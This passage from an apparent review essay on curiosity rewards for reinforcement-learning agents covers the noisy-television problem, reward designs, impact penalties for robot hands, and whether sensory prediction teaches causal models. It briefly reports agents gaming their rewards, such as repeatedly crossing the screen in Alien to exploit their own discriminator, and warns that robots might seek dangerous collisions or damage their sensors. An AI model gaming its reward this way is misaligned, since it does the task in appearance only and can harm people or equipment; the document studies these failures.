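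The test was a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, the pattern changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps the researchers measured the model's error on the predictable half, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random Network Distillation on the pattern | 6.84 |
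| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random Network Distillation on the position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicted "half black, half white" for every pixel would score 7.07. The agent with the plain error reward did no better, so it had learned nothing about the predictable half of its world. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in that half, compared with 43% for random movement.

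The bad result for one-step progress is the most instructive, because in principle this reward should have solved the problem. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes the result to the variability of a single measurement. The measurement may also be biased, since the model is tested on the same outcome it has just trained on. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, the pixel turns out to be 1, and a training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The error on that pixel has dropped by 0.05. Next time the pixel is 0, the prediction moves back, and the error drops again. The model learns nothing but appears to make progress on every visit, while on a predictable pixel the drops shrink as the model learns. The critic trains on the same measurements, so it must inherit some of this bias. But it also generalizes from similar cells, so it can predict a low final error for a predictable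 cell that the model hasn't yet mastered.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) avoids the bias. An error network estimates how wrong the previous version of the model would have been in a situation. The reward is that estimate minus the current model's error on a fresh outcome. Neither version has trained on that outcome, so for a coin flip the two errors are equal on average.

Their study is also one of the broadest recent comparisons of rewards with and without noise. In one experiment the agent drove a small car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an additional control froze the car and replaced the sensor readings with random numbers. Five of the seven rewards did as follows, averaged over five runs:

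| Reward | Regions visited without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Random Network Distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0 | 13.2 |

Noise reduced exploration least with the learning-progress reward, but without noise that reward led to less exploration than ensemble disagreement or even the plain error in inverse-dynamics features. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, since its results varied by about 15 points from run to run. The reward that subtracts a predicted variance, from *How to Stay Curious*, was meant to avoid noisy televisions, but it did badly in both versions. A method can apparently identify noise correctly in the long run and still explore poorly while it is learning to do so.

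In a three-room 3D maze, an agent rewarded for learning progress reached the most places when one wall showed static, and again when a random photograph replaced the camera image whenever the agent stood idle. In the maze without noise, a reward for reaching places far in time from those already visited did slightly better. Across three Atari games, each tested with and without noise, learning progress scored highest in four of the six tests. The reward that handles noise better therefore does worse where there is little noise, so a designer needs some idea of how noisy the robot's surroundings will be.

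Other designs measure progress for each goal instead of each action. In *Tracking Emotions*, Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020) simulated a robot that moves a camera and records its recent errors for each view it tries to reach. The robot prefers views where its error is falling steeply.

### Paying for information about what comes later

Azar and colleagues use a different subtraction to cancel noise. Their agent makes two predictions of an observation a few steps ahead, one without the latest observation and one with it. The reward is the first prediction's loss minus the second's, so it measures how much the latest observation helped. Static on a television doesn't help to predict later static, so both losses are large but nearly equal, and the agent gets almost no reward for watching it.

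This works for noise that disappears at once, but not for a die that stays where it fell. Before the agent looks at the die, it has a one in six chance of predicting what the die will show three steps later. After looking, it can be certain, so the look earns a reward of up to $\ln 6$, or 1.79, and rolling again makes another such reward possible. Each time, the agent learns the present state of the die but nothing new about how dice behave. An agent can therefore keep itself very well informed about its surroundings without improving its knowledge of any causal mechanism.

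### Noise in the sense of touch

Ensemble disagreement should also stop rewarding a random outcome eventually, since all the models come to predict the same average, but this takes longer when the outcome is noisier. If each model has trained on its own sample of $n$ outcomes with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance between their predictions is about $\sigma^2/n$. For the leaning arm, whose outcomes have a variance of 9, this is about 1 after nine presses and 0.01 after 900. A noisy contact can therefore attract the arm for some time before the reward fades. The agent also has to train and run several models, which Hou and colleagues consider a significant drawback.

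Iten and colleagues chose disagreement as the reward for TACEX, their touch-driven robot, partly for this reason. They object that the reward Rajeswar and colleagues used earlier, the error in predicting touch from vision, can mix reducible uncertainty with randomness. The leaning arm supports their objection because its reward never fades.

Iten and colleagues have not tested TACEX with noisy or drifting touch sensors, so what follows is a guess. Steady noise may be less serious than drift, because the models can average it out. If a fingertip's readings drift, old recordings no longer match new ones, and models trained on different samples of them could keep disagreeing about a familiar block.

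### Discounting the errors that a robot arm expects

A robot can also produce large errors easily by making large movements. A violent swing changes more of the camera image than a careful one, so the model's prediction is further off. *Learning to See through Action* addresses this with DySCOVER, a system in which a simulated robot arm collects images to improve its own vision.

The robot's vision network compresses each image and reconstructs it. A world model predicts the next compressed image from the current one and the action. One part of the reward is the reconstruction error, which favours unfamiliar images. The other part starts from the world model's error $e_t$ and compares it with $b_t$, the error that a slowly updated network expects for this situation and movement:

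$$\bar r_t = \max\big(0,\; \ln(e_t + \epsilon) - \ln(b_t + \epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite. If a violent swing usually produces an error of 8 and does so again, it earns nothing. If a gentle nudge usually produces 0.1 and this time produces 0.2, it earns $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

The main experiment used an arm with a five-fingered hand and no objects, and lasted 10 million steps. The researchers then measured how accurately the vision network reconstructed 3,000 separate images. The comparison is with a robot that received only the reconstruction part of the reward:

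| How the robot chose its movements | Change in reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| At random | +25.9% |
| World model's error only | −3.7% |
| Reconstruction error plus world model's error | −6.8% |
| Reconstruction error plus adjusted error | −14.5% |

The adjustment roughly doubled the benefit of adding the world model, and the arm moved more smoothly. Results varied by about 2% to 4% over three repetitions, so the 14.5% is reliable but the 3.7% may not be. On a different arm, the adjusted reward reduced the error by 9.5%. After another million training steps with objects in the scene, the robot with the adjusted reward pushed objects more than five centimetres about 18% more often than the one with only the reconstruction reward.

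These experiments show that the adjustment helps with big movements, but they did not test whether it copes with randomness, because they had no television, random button or other deliberate source of noise. The formula gives some reason to doubt that it does. Suppose an outcome is random and produces an error of 1 or 9 with equal chance, so the expected error is 5. An error of 9 gives a reward of $\ln(9/5) = 0.59$, and an error of 1 gives zero because the formula cuts off negative values. The average reward is 0.29, and it never fades. Since only the ratio of actual to expected error matters, errors of 0.01 and 0.09 would give nearly the same rewards if $\epsilon$ is small enough, so faint sensor noise could be rewarded as much as a real surprise. The researchers also measured only image quality, and they leave to future work whether the robot's vision helps with a task such as handling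 objects.

### Rewards that run out, and tricks that don't

Any reward that fades with learning can fade too soon. The matching reward did so in Qbert, where the sound of a jump became familiar long before the agent had learned where to jump. Rewards that subtract noise can also treat a hidden cause as noise. Suppose a magnet is fixed under part of the table and the box has an iron base, so the box slides on some pushes and sticks on others. A model that can't detect the magnet will do no better than predict the average outcome, so a critic will learn to predict a high error and the reward will drop to zero. The agent then leaves the box alone, although comparing a few pushes in different places would have revealed that something under the table was holding it. This is a serious limitation for an agent that is supposed to discover causes, although *Curiosity-Critic* presents it as an efficient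 use of a limited model, since the agent concentrates on what its model can learn.

A faded reward can recover if the agent still reaches something new. When Hou and colleagues trained their agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, its intrinsic reward declined steadily, then jumped after about 20 million steps when the agent entered a new part of the game. But the agent had to get there after most of its incentive to explore had gone.

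The opposite fault is a trick that keeps earning reward. In Alien, Dean and colleagues' agents triggered a sound by moving quickly from one side of the screen to the other. The sound came slightly late, when the picture had already changed, so the discriminator had trouble matching the two. The agents repeated the crossing continuously, exploiting a weakness in their own discriminator instead of finding an interesting part of the game. If the delay is constant rather than random, a discriminator with a longer memory could learn it, and the trick would stop working.

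Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both paddles in two-player Pong, and the rallies became longer and longer. Eventually one lasted so long that the Atari emulator broke down, cycling through random background colours and no longer responding to the players. The agents had presumably been pursuing only long rallies, but the broken screen was much like a noisy television.

### Collisions and damaged sensors

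A robot that seeks collisions does what its designers want on a billiard table, but the same incentive is dangerous near people, as Gan and colleagues recognised with their example of a car that seeks out honking. Dean and colleagues describe a less obvious danger, that a robot might learn to damage its own sensors. If the robot's arm knocks its microphone loose, every familiar object sounds different, and each new combination of sight and sound earns a reward until the discriminator adapts, with no penalty for the damage.

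*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that many tasks, such as hammering a nail, need a brief high force, so limiting the motors enough to make the robot safe would prevent these tasks. Huang and colleagues instead penalized hard impacts and made the robot curious about the penalty.

They define an impact as the increase in force from one step to the next, $m_t = \max(0, f_{t+1} - f_t)$. Small impacts are unavoidable, so the penalty grows slowly at first:

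$$P_t = -\big(1 - a(m_t)\big)\, m_t, \qquad a(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2(m-2)}} .$$

The factor $a$ represents how acceptable an impact is. The penalty is 0.12 for an increase of 1 newton, 1 for an increase of 2, and 4.99 for an increase of 5. A hand that builds up to 20 newtons in twenty equal steps (one second at the robot's control rate) receives a total penalty of about 2.4, compared with 20 if it reaches that force in a single step.

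With this penalty alone the robot avoids all contact, so it also needs a reason to touch things. An ensemble of five networks predicts the penalty, and the robot earns a reward for surprise when they are wrong. A plain surprise reward would make a violent blow attractive as long as its exact cost was hard to predict. Huang and colleagues therefore combine surprise $S_t$ and penalty so that each contact contributes

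$$\alpha_t\, S_t + (1-\alpha_t)\, P_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 for mild penalties and close to 0 for severe ones. Suppose two contacts both have a surprise of 1. The mild one has $\alpha_t = 0.98$ and a penalty of 0.12, and contributes about 0.98. The violent one has $\alpha_t = 0.01$ and a penalty of 5, and contributes about −4.94. The robot can still learn from a mild surprise, but for a severe one it only needs to know that the contact hurts.

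In simulation, a five-fingered robot hand explored a single block without a task. With ordinary curiosity and no penalty, the hardest impact in an attempt was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. The penalty reduced this to below 5 newtons. However, with the penalty and ordinary curiosity, the hand mostly tried unusual finger positions and touched the block little. When it was curious about the penalty instead, it touched the block often and gently.

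The researchers then rewarded the hand for pressing the block with more than 5 newtons. Without a penalty, it learned this quickly but handled the block roughly. With the penalty, only the hands that were curious about the penalty learned the task, and they learned it as fast as the rough ones. In a harder version, any impact above 3 newtons "broke" the block, which ended the attempt and deducted half a point. A hand trained on the task reward alone broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it, so the hand had to be gentle to succeed. The results were similar on a real hand with a foam block, over 25,000 steps and three runs per method.

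This is good evidence that a designer can combine curiosity with care, at least for one hand and one block. It also supports choosing carefully what the agent is curious about, since ordinary surprise about the hand's own movements drew it away from the object. But the penalty only discourages rough contact and does not prevent it. An untrained hand must still make some hard impacts to learn that they are penalised. And because the penalty counts only increases in force, a hand that slowly built up to a crushing grip would incur little penalty on the way and none for holding it. Huang and colleagues suggest penalising total force as well. Even that would cover only contact that the force sensors detect, so it would not protect a glass that the arm's elbow pushes off the table.

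## Does predicting the senses teach an agent what causes what?

If a designer has dealt with noise and damage, and the agent spends its training on contacts it can learn from, Gan and colleagues expect the agent to learn causes. Their argument, in its strongest form, starts from the fact that a collision causes its sound, so if the agent drove into the object, its action caused the sound. The reward sends the agent back wherever its predictions still fail. Once the predictor succeeds everywhere, it has learned by experiment what each action does in each situation. Lange and Kording give the argument some support by noting that causal learning is dramatically simpler when an agent acts on the world than when it watches.

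Gan and colleagues say that earlier systems mostly learned which sights and sounds correspond, whereas theirs treats a sound as the effect of an action. For example, the agent should infer from an aircraft's position and the decision to shoot that an explosion will follow. They conclude that sound is a powerful way for agents to build a causal model of the physical world.

The collision counts support the modest claim that the agent seeks out informative events. Whether it also predicts the effects of its actions depends on how it chose those actions. The claim that it learns a lasting causal model needs separate evidence.

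### When predicting an outcome means predicting an effect

A predictor trains on recordings. It learns $p(s \mid h, a)$, the chance of a sound $s$ after the agent had the information $h$ and took the action $a$. The effect of the action is $p(s \mid h, do(a))$, the chance of the sound if someone imposes the action from outside. Let $z$ stand for anything else that affects the sound, such as whether a box is hollow. Then

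$$p(s \mid h, a) = \sum_z p(s \mid h, a, z)\, p(z \mid h, a),$$

$$p(s \mid h, do(a)) = \sum_z p(s \mid h, a, z)\, p(z \mid h).$$

Only the last factor differs. In the recordings, hollow boxes are weighted by how common they were when the agent chose this action, whereas under an intervention they are weighted by how common they are in that situation generally. If the agent's choice gives no information about $z$ beyond what $h$ gives, the two factors are equal, and the learned prediction is a correct causal prediction.

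*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves this result for world models of robot arms and states its conditions. The policy may choose actions using only randomness and information that the predictor also receives. It must sometimes try the action in that situation, because otherwise the predictor has nothing to learn from. Imposing the action must also leave the rest of the physics unchanged. The predictor doesn't need to know $z$. An arm that can't tell hollow boxes from solid ones will strike both alike, and its predictor will learn the correct average effect.

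Gan and colleagues' agent probably meets the condition on information, because its policy and its predictor both encode the game's images. But their formal definition of a state also includes the sound clip. If the policy received the last sound and the predictor did not, the guarantee would not hold.

### A policy that knows more than its predictor

An example with 1,000 boxes that look the same, half of them hollow and half solid, shows what goes wrong in that case. A hit makes a loud knock with probability 0.9 if the box is hollow and 0.1 if it is solid. The policy receives each box's weight and hits 80% of the hollow boxes and 20% of the solid ones. The predictor receives the picture and the action, but not the weight.

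| | Boxes | Boxes hit | Loud knocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow | 500 | 400 | 360 |
| Solid | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 370 |

The predictor learns that a hit makes a loud knock with probability $370/500 = 0.74$. But if an experimenter made the arm hit all 1,000 boxes, 450 hollow and 50 solid ones would make a loud knock, so the true probability that hitting a box causes one is 0.50. For the 500 boxes that the arm left alone, the probability would have been 0.26. Data from another million boxes would make the estimate of 0.74 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.50.

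Adding the weight to the predictor's input would solve the problem, because the predictor would then learn 0.9 for light boxes and 0.1 for heavy ones. Adding a little randomness to the policy doesn't help much. If the arm ignores the weight and flips a coin for one box in ten, the predictor still learns 0.72. It would learn 0.50 if it trained only on the hits that the coin decided.

A curious policy would favour whatever the predictor finds hardest, which need not produce a fair sample. Suppose the predictor expects a loud knock with probability 0.74. Under the log-loss reward that Gan and colleagues use, the policy would receive an average of 1.24 for hitting a solid box and 0.41 for hitting a hollow one. It would therefore shift towards solid boxes until it hit both kinds equally often, and the bias would disappear. But this result depends on the probabilities in the example. If solid boxes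 were loud half the time instead of one time in ten, their sound would be the hardest to predict, and the policy would end up hitting only solid boxes. The predictor would then learn a probability of 0.50, although the average over both kinds of box would be 0.70.

In practice, a policy can easily have information that the predictor lacks. In MiniTouch, the policy received touch readings, while the network that predicted force had only the camera image. A policy with memory could also use information from an earlier knock on a box, which a single image doesn't show.

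No learning algorithm can work out what an action causes from such recordings alone. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this with two tiny worlds. In both, a demonstrator sees a coin that the recording leaves out and chooses action 1 for heads and action 0 for tails. The outcome copies the action in the first world and the coin in the second, so both produce identical recordings, in which action and outcome always match. But if someone imposes action 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first world and is 1 only half the time in the second.

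Yang and colleagues also prove that even unbiased recordings determine only the average effect of an action, not what a different action would have done to the same box. Suppose hits from the left and hits from the right are each loud half the time. The same boxes might be loud from both sides, or every box might be loud from exactly one side. An arm that strikes each box only once would collect the same data either way.

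### Which predictors receive the action

Several of the sound and touch designs leave the action out of the prediction altogether:

| Reward | What the network receives | What it predicts | Action included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory events | Image and action | Type of the next sound | Yes |
| Matching sights and sounds | Image and sound | Whether they belong together | No |
| Intrinsic Sound Curiosity Module | Three images | Whether there is a sound | No |
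| Touch-based Curiosity | Image | Force on the gripper | No |
| TACEX | Observation and action | Next picture and touch | Yes |

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that networks that aren't given the action learn which sensations go together, averaged over whatever behaviour produced their data. For the arm that leaned on a box with 2 or 8 newtons equally often, the best prediction from the picture was 5 newtons. If the arm starts to press hard nine times in ten, the best prediction for the same picture rises to 7.4 newtons although the box hasn't changed, so the network has partly learned how hard the arm tends to press.

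So the image-to-touch network alone is not a model of what the arm's movements do. The complete agent may still have such a model, since a designer could chain this network with the agent's visual forward model. The forward model would predict the next picture from the action, and the image-to-touch network would predict the force from that picture. The policy must also have learned which movements lead to useful contact, because the arm opened the door in nearly every attempt. But when a network doesn't receive the action as input, predicting forces or sounds well does not show that it has learned what the agent's actions cause.

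A network that receives the action as input may not use it. If an arm nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, the network can predict the outcome almost as well from the picture alone. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a world model can degenerate in this way into predicting the policy's usual behaviour.

*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) measured how weakly one type of world model responded to its action input. The researchers swapped one action for another and compared the change in the true outcome with the change in the model's prediction, using only cases in which the swap made a clearly visible difference. The median true change was about 190 times as large as the median change in the prediction in one training run, and about 44 times as large in another.

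Curiosity should reduce this problem, because the agent gets a larger reward for an unusual action whose result it predicts badly than for a familiar one. But when the reward is based on prediction error, the agent has to try the unusual action by chance before it can be rewarded for it, and a policy that has come to repeat the same actions rarely tries others.

### Two early tests of learned physics

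In *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues tested a curious agent's model directly. The agent moved around a simulated room and could push and turn objects of 16 shapes. Its world model had to infer from successive images which action the agent had taken. A second network predicted how wrong the world model would be after each possible action, and the agent favoured actions with high predicted error. Another curious agent sought errors in its predictions of future image features, and a third agent moved at random.

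The test set came from a separate random policy, so no hidden factor could have influenced its actions. The prediction results below are for 4,800 cases in which an object was within reach:

| | Random movement | Curious about actions | Curious about future features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent with objects (%) | 0.4 | 61.1 | 12.8 |
| Accuracy on the force applied (%) | 42.1 | 51.1 | 45.1 |
| Accuracy on the torque applied (%) | 41.3 | 43.2 | 43.2 |

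This is better evidence than a collision count, because it shows that the experience a curious agent collects can improve a model. But about 150 times as much contact raised accuracy by only nine percentage points on forces and two on torques. The model also inferred actions from their results rather than predicting the results. And since the test used the same simulator and the same 16 shapes, it can't show whether the knowledge would carry over to a different simulator or to new shapes.

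In *Intrinsic Motivation Driven Intuitive Physics Learning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Yoon, 2019), an agent pushed simulated balls, and its reward was the error of a model that predicted how the balls would move. The model predicted their positions one video frame ahead to within 2 millimetres, although a ball could travel 18 centimetres in that time. The model was trained on pairs of balls but also worked when the agent pushed several at once.

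When the model predicted ten frames ahead, its errors added up and the predicted balls veered off the true paths. After thousands of interactions, it still hadn't learned that balls cannot pass through each other. Choi and Yoon suspect that a wrong prediction first placed one ball partly inside another, and that the model then had to continue from a situation that never occurs in the training data. So a model can predict each step very accurately and still not learn a basic fact about solid objects.

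The model also received every ball's mass and size as inputs, so it never had to discover hidden properties, which sound and touch should help reveal. The study didn't compare the curious agent with one that acted at random, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from curiosity.

### Accurate predictions, wrong laws

More recent tests examine whether systems that predict accurately have also learned physical laws. They don't involve curiosity rewards, but the argument for curiosity depends on this being true.

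In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its answers. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law of gravitation. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

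Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the network's design. The earlier network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs, and varied how many past positions the network received. When it received only the last two, they could read the force off its internal activity with an $R^2$ of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. When it received 100, they could read off the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9, but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998. With 100 positions, the network had apparently fitted an ellipse to them and continued along it instead of computing a force.

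The network that fitted ellipses also made the more accurate predictions. Training for accuracy alone can therefore favour a model without the mechanism, and an agent rewarded for its model's errors has no incentive to prefer a model that includes it.

A physical quantity that can be read off a network's activity may not have been learned. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) examined six untrained copies of DreamerV3, a widely used world model, and found quantities whose correlation with a pendulum's energy reached 0.908. Training did add something, since the trained models contained a quantity much like energy that stayed nearly constant. But that quantity drifted when a model predicted further ahead from its own predictions.

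Some of the evidence is positive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video generators to predict how a suspended object swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Although the training objective contained no physics, most of the models reproduced even a subtle effect called softening, in which the pull back to the centre grows less than proportionally at wide angles. Softening made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training data. When the researchers released the object at 60 degrees, five models followed the true motion given two seconds of history, but only one did so from a single frame.

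Li and colleagues also found that the models learned sustained motion more faithfully than brief impacts. This is discouraging for rewards based on sound and touch, which direct an agent mainly towards impacts. However, a curious agent would collect far more examples of impacts.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends partly on the data. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) give the example of an object circling a centre at distance 1. Its path fits both an attraction that weakens with the square of the distance and a spring-like pull that grows with distance, so even an endless, perfect recording of the orbit can't show which law holds. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 can, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. Yuan and Liu prove that, under certain technical conditions, a learner can recover the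 law if and only if the available experiments can tell every pair of candidate laws apart.

This result is a better argument for curiosity than the one from sound alone. Suppose an ensemble contains one model for each law. Both models predict the same orbit, so their disagreement is zero for the orbit, but it is $0.875^2 = 0.77$ for the release. An agent rewarded for disagreement would choose the release, which reveals the law. The argument works only if the ensemble contains both laws and the agent can carry out the release. Five networks that had all fitted the circle in the same way might agree about the release and all be wrong.

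### What the theorems on world models require

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, proves two theorems about agents that keep making good decisions across a large range of changes to their environment. Such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model. The theorems measure decisions by regret, which is how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible one. If the regret is zero, the agent's decisions determine the full causal structure among all variables that affect the score. If the regret is small, they determine an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

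The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices, and a bet shows how. The agent bets on whether a strike will be loud, and a correct bet earns one point. With a known probability $q$, the experimenter silences the strike. If the strike would otherwise be loud with probability $p$, the best bet changes from "loud" to "quiet" when

$$(1-q)\,p = \tfrac12 .$$

If the agent changes its bet at $q = 4/9$, then $p$ must be 0.9. Anyone who observes the bets can calculate this, so the agent's policy must contain the information. The full proof uses many such mixtures of interventions to recover the whole causal graph.

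The result requires the agent to have low regret under interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, and to know which intervention has occurred. The agent's decision must also leave the environment unchanged, so the proof covers an agent placing a bet but not a robot pushing an object. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this last condition, but their proof relies on it.

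Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do change their environment. Their agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices one can then calculate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

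$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and 0.05 if it can handle 201. In a small simulated world, Richens and colleagues extracted a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state of a world whose rules never change. It also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent need not contain any world model.

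Both theorems assume that an agent is competent and derive what it must know. A curious agent's training doesn't ensure this competence. Its policy pursues events it failed to predict, usually without being given goals, and its reward doesn't measure how well it decides after a change. It also doesn't observe the complete state, since its camera can't show, for example, whether a box is hollow. The language-learning robots from Okinawa come closest to showing the required competence, since they carried out 85% of the orders they had not trained on. But each order was a single goal, and the bound doesn't limit the error when $n = 1$.

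Even an agent that met the conditions of the 2025 theorem could lack some causal knowledge. In a world where all hollow boxes are red, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether the colour depends on the hollowness or the hollowness on the colour. It needs to know which is true once somebody repaints a box. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world. Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, as with the boxes whose weight nobody recorded.

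### A test that would decide the matter

None of the sound and touch studies discussed so far tested whether a predictor remains accurate when someone deliberately changes the causes. Such a test would be fairly easy to run in a simulator. One agent would explore with a sound or touch reward, one with vision-only curiosity, and one at random, all for the same number of steps. The experimenter would then train identical predictors on the three sets of recordings, with the action as an input, and freeze them before testing them on the changed causes. Differences between their scores would have to come from the experience each agent collected.

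Four changes would separate causal knowledge from associations:

| Change | Prediction from association | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Paint a solid block red | A hollow knock | A solid knock |
| Wrap a box in felt | No sound, so no contact and no movement | No sound, but the same movement |
| Let a coin decide which boxes to hit | Loud with probability 0.74 | Loud with probability 0.50 |
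| Use a movement absent from training | The usual result for that picture | The result of the new movement |

Each change is a fair test only if the predictor has enough information about the altered object. A picture can't reveal what a repainted block is made of, so the predictor should receive the sound of one earlier tap. Similarly, it needs a few strikes on the felt-covered box before the test. The experimenter could also play a knock through a loudspeaker. A causal model should not predict that this sound will move the box.

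The predictor could not pass the coin test if the policy that feels the weight chose every training hit. A coin flip should therefore decide some of the hits, and the predictor should receive a label marking which ones. About 100 coin-decided hits would be enough to confirm the true value, because the standard error would be about 0.05 and the two predictions differ by 0.24.

Testing untried movements also needs care, because the data may not determine their results. The experimenter could let the agents push light boxes only to the left and heavy boxes only to the right, and then test the opposite pairings. By restoring the simulator to the same state before each of two movements, the experimenter could measure the true difference between their results and compare it with the predicted difference. A reference model with access to the true weights and materials, like the one Vafa and colleagues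 used, would show whether the test is solvable.

The four scores should stay separate, because success on one kind of change may not carry over to another. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang (2026) built general physical principles into a world model. The model predicted the effect of changing one physical parameter to a new value 2 to 17 times better than a linear model. But when Wang changed parameters without specifying how they enter the equations, the errors were 7 to a billion times larger than under familiar conditions.

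If the sound or touch agent's predictor beat the other two only on familiar objects, its reward would have improved the training data without producing a causal model. If it clearly beat both on the changed objects, that would be the first direct support for Gan and colleagues' hypothesis. The policy might still not use that knowledge, which the experimenter could check by giving the arm a task with the repainted block.

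## Would a reward aimed at causes or control work better?

With a sensory-prediction reward, an agent would learn about causes only as a by-product. Some researchers have tried to encourage causal learning more directly, by rewarding experiments that reveal a hidden property of an object or settle an uncertain causal link. Others use empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in situations where its actions make a predictable difference.

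### Sorting blocks by experiment

The direct approach goes back largely to *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020), which rewarded a simulated robot for finding movements that sort objects by a single hidden property. The three-fingered robot handled one block at a time and wasn't told that the blocks differed in mass, size and shape.

The robot performs the same six-step sequence of movements on every block, and the simulator resets the scene in between. A program splits the blocks' recorded paths into two groups, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and computes the reward:

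$$r = \min_{o \in C_1,\, o' \in C_2} d(o, o') \;-\; \max_{o,\, o'' \in C_1} d(o, o'') \;-\; \max_{o',\, o''' \in C_2} d(o', o''') .$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two paths. The reward is high if the groups are far apart and the paths within each group are nearly the same. Suppose the robot tries two sequences on five blocks, with these invented results:

| Movement | Result for each block (cm) | Gap between groups | Spread within groups | Reward |
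|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10, 10, 9, 1, 0 | 8 | 1 and 1 | 6 |
| Push | 9, 7, 5, 4, 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 | −3 |

How far a pushed block slides depends on its mass, its shape and the friction under it, so the results are spread out. Whether a firmly gripped block leaves the ground depends only on its mass. Sontakke and colleagues assume that hidden properties act independently and that each adds complexity to the results. Results that fall neatly into two groups should therefore have few causes.

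To find a good sequence, the robot tries 30, uses the best three to generate the next 30, and repeats this for ten rounds. With 60 blocks, the first experiment alone takes 18,000 trials. The robot then treats each group as if all its blocks had the same mass, and looks for a new experiment that divides the group by another property. The number of experiments doubles with each property, so this approach would not work for hundreds of properties.

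The robot found experiments that make sense to a human observer. It learned to grasp and lift blocks to separate heavy from light, and to push them gently so that spheres rolled and cubes did not. But the researchers' choice of what to record influenced what it tried. It learned to lift when they gave it only the height of each block, and to push when they gave it only one horizontal coordinate.

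A second policy then received the group labels as input and learned to move a block to a target position. The blocks weighed between 0.1 and 0.5 kilograms in training and 0.7 or 0.75 kilograms in the test. Over ten runs, this policy did much better than one trained on the same blocks without the labels. The comparison shows that knowing whether a block is heavy helps, and that the robot can learn this from its experiments. It doesn't show that causal curiosity teaches this better than another exploration reward would, because the other policy had no labels at all.

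This method would handle the repainted block in the test proposed earlier. The robot classifies blocks by what happens in the experiment, so it would still group a solid block painted red with the other solid ones. However, the formula has a weakness that the simulated blocks did not expose. If a movement makes a block stick or slide by chance, the results also form two tight groups and the reward is high, although the groups reflect no property of the blocks. Repeating the experiment on the same block would reveal this, but the reward doesn't require repetition.

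The causal curiosity reward can also conflict with a task. When Sontakke and colleagues added it to a task reward for lifting, the robot did worse, because the task reward favoured lifting every block while causal curiosity favoured lifting only some of them.

Aoun Durand, Joffily and Khamassi (2024), in *Incentivizing Exploration With Causal Curiosity as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that the robot ends up with labels for objects but no explicit model of which variables affect which. Their own agent keeps a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and earns a reward whenever new data change the graph. In blackjack, it did 2.19% better than a standard learning algorithm, a small gain in a game with little causal structure to discover. Rewarding any change is also risky, because an agent whose graph keeps switching between two wrong versions would earn more than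 one whose graph is right from the start.

### Causal links that switch on and off

Pushing a door opens it unless it is locked. An agent with a single causal graph must either include or omit the link from pushing to opening, and either choice will be wrong some of the time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, built an agent that learns several graphs and when each one applies. They call the collection a meta-causal graph.

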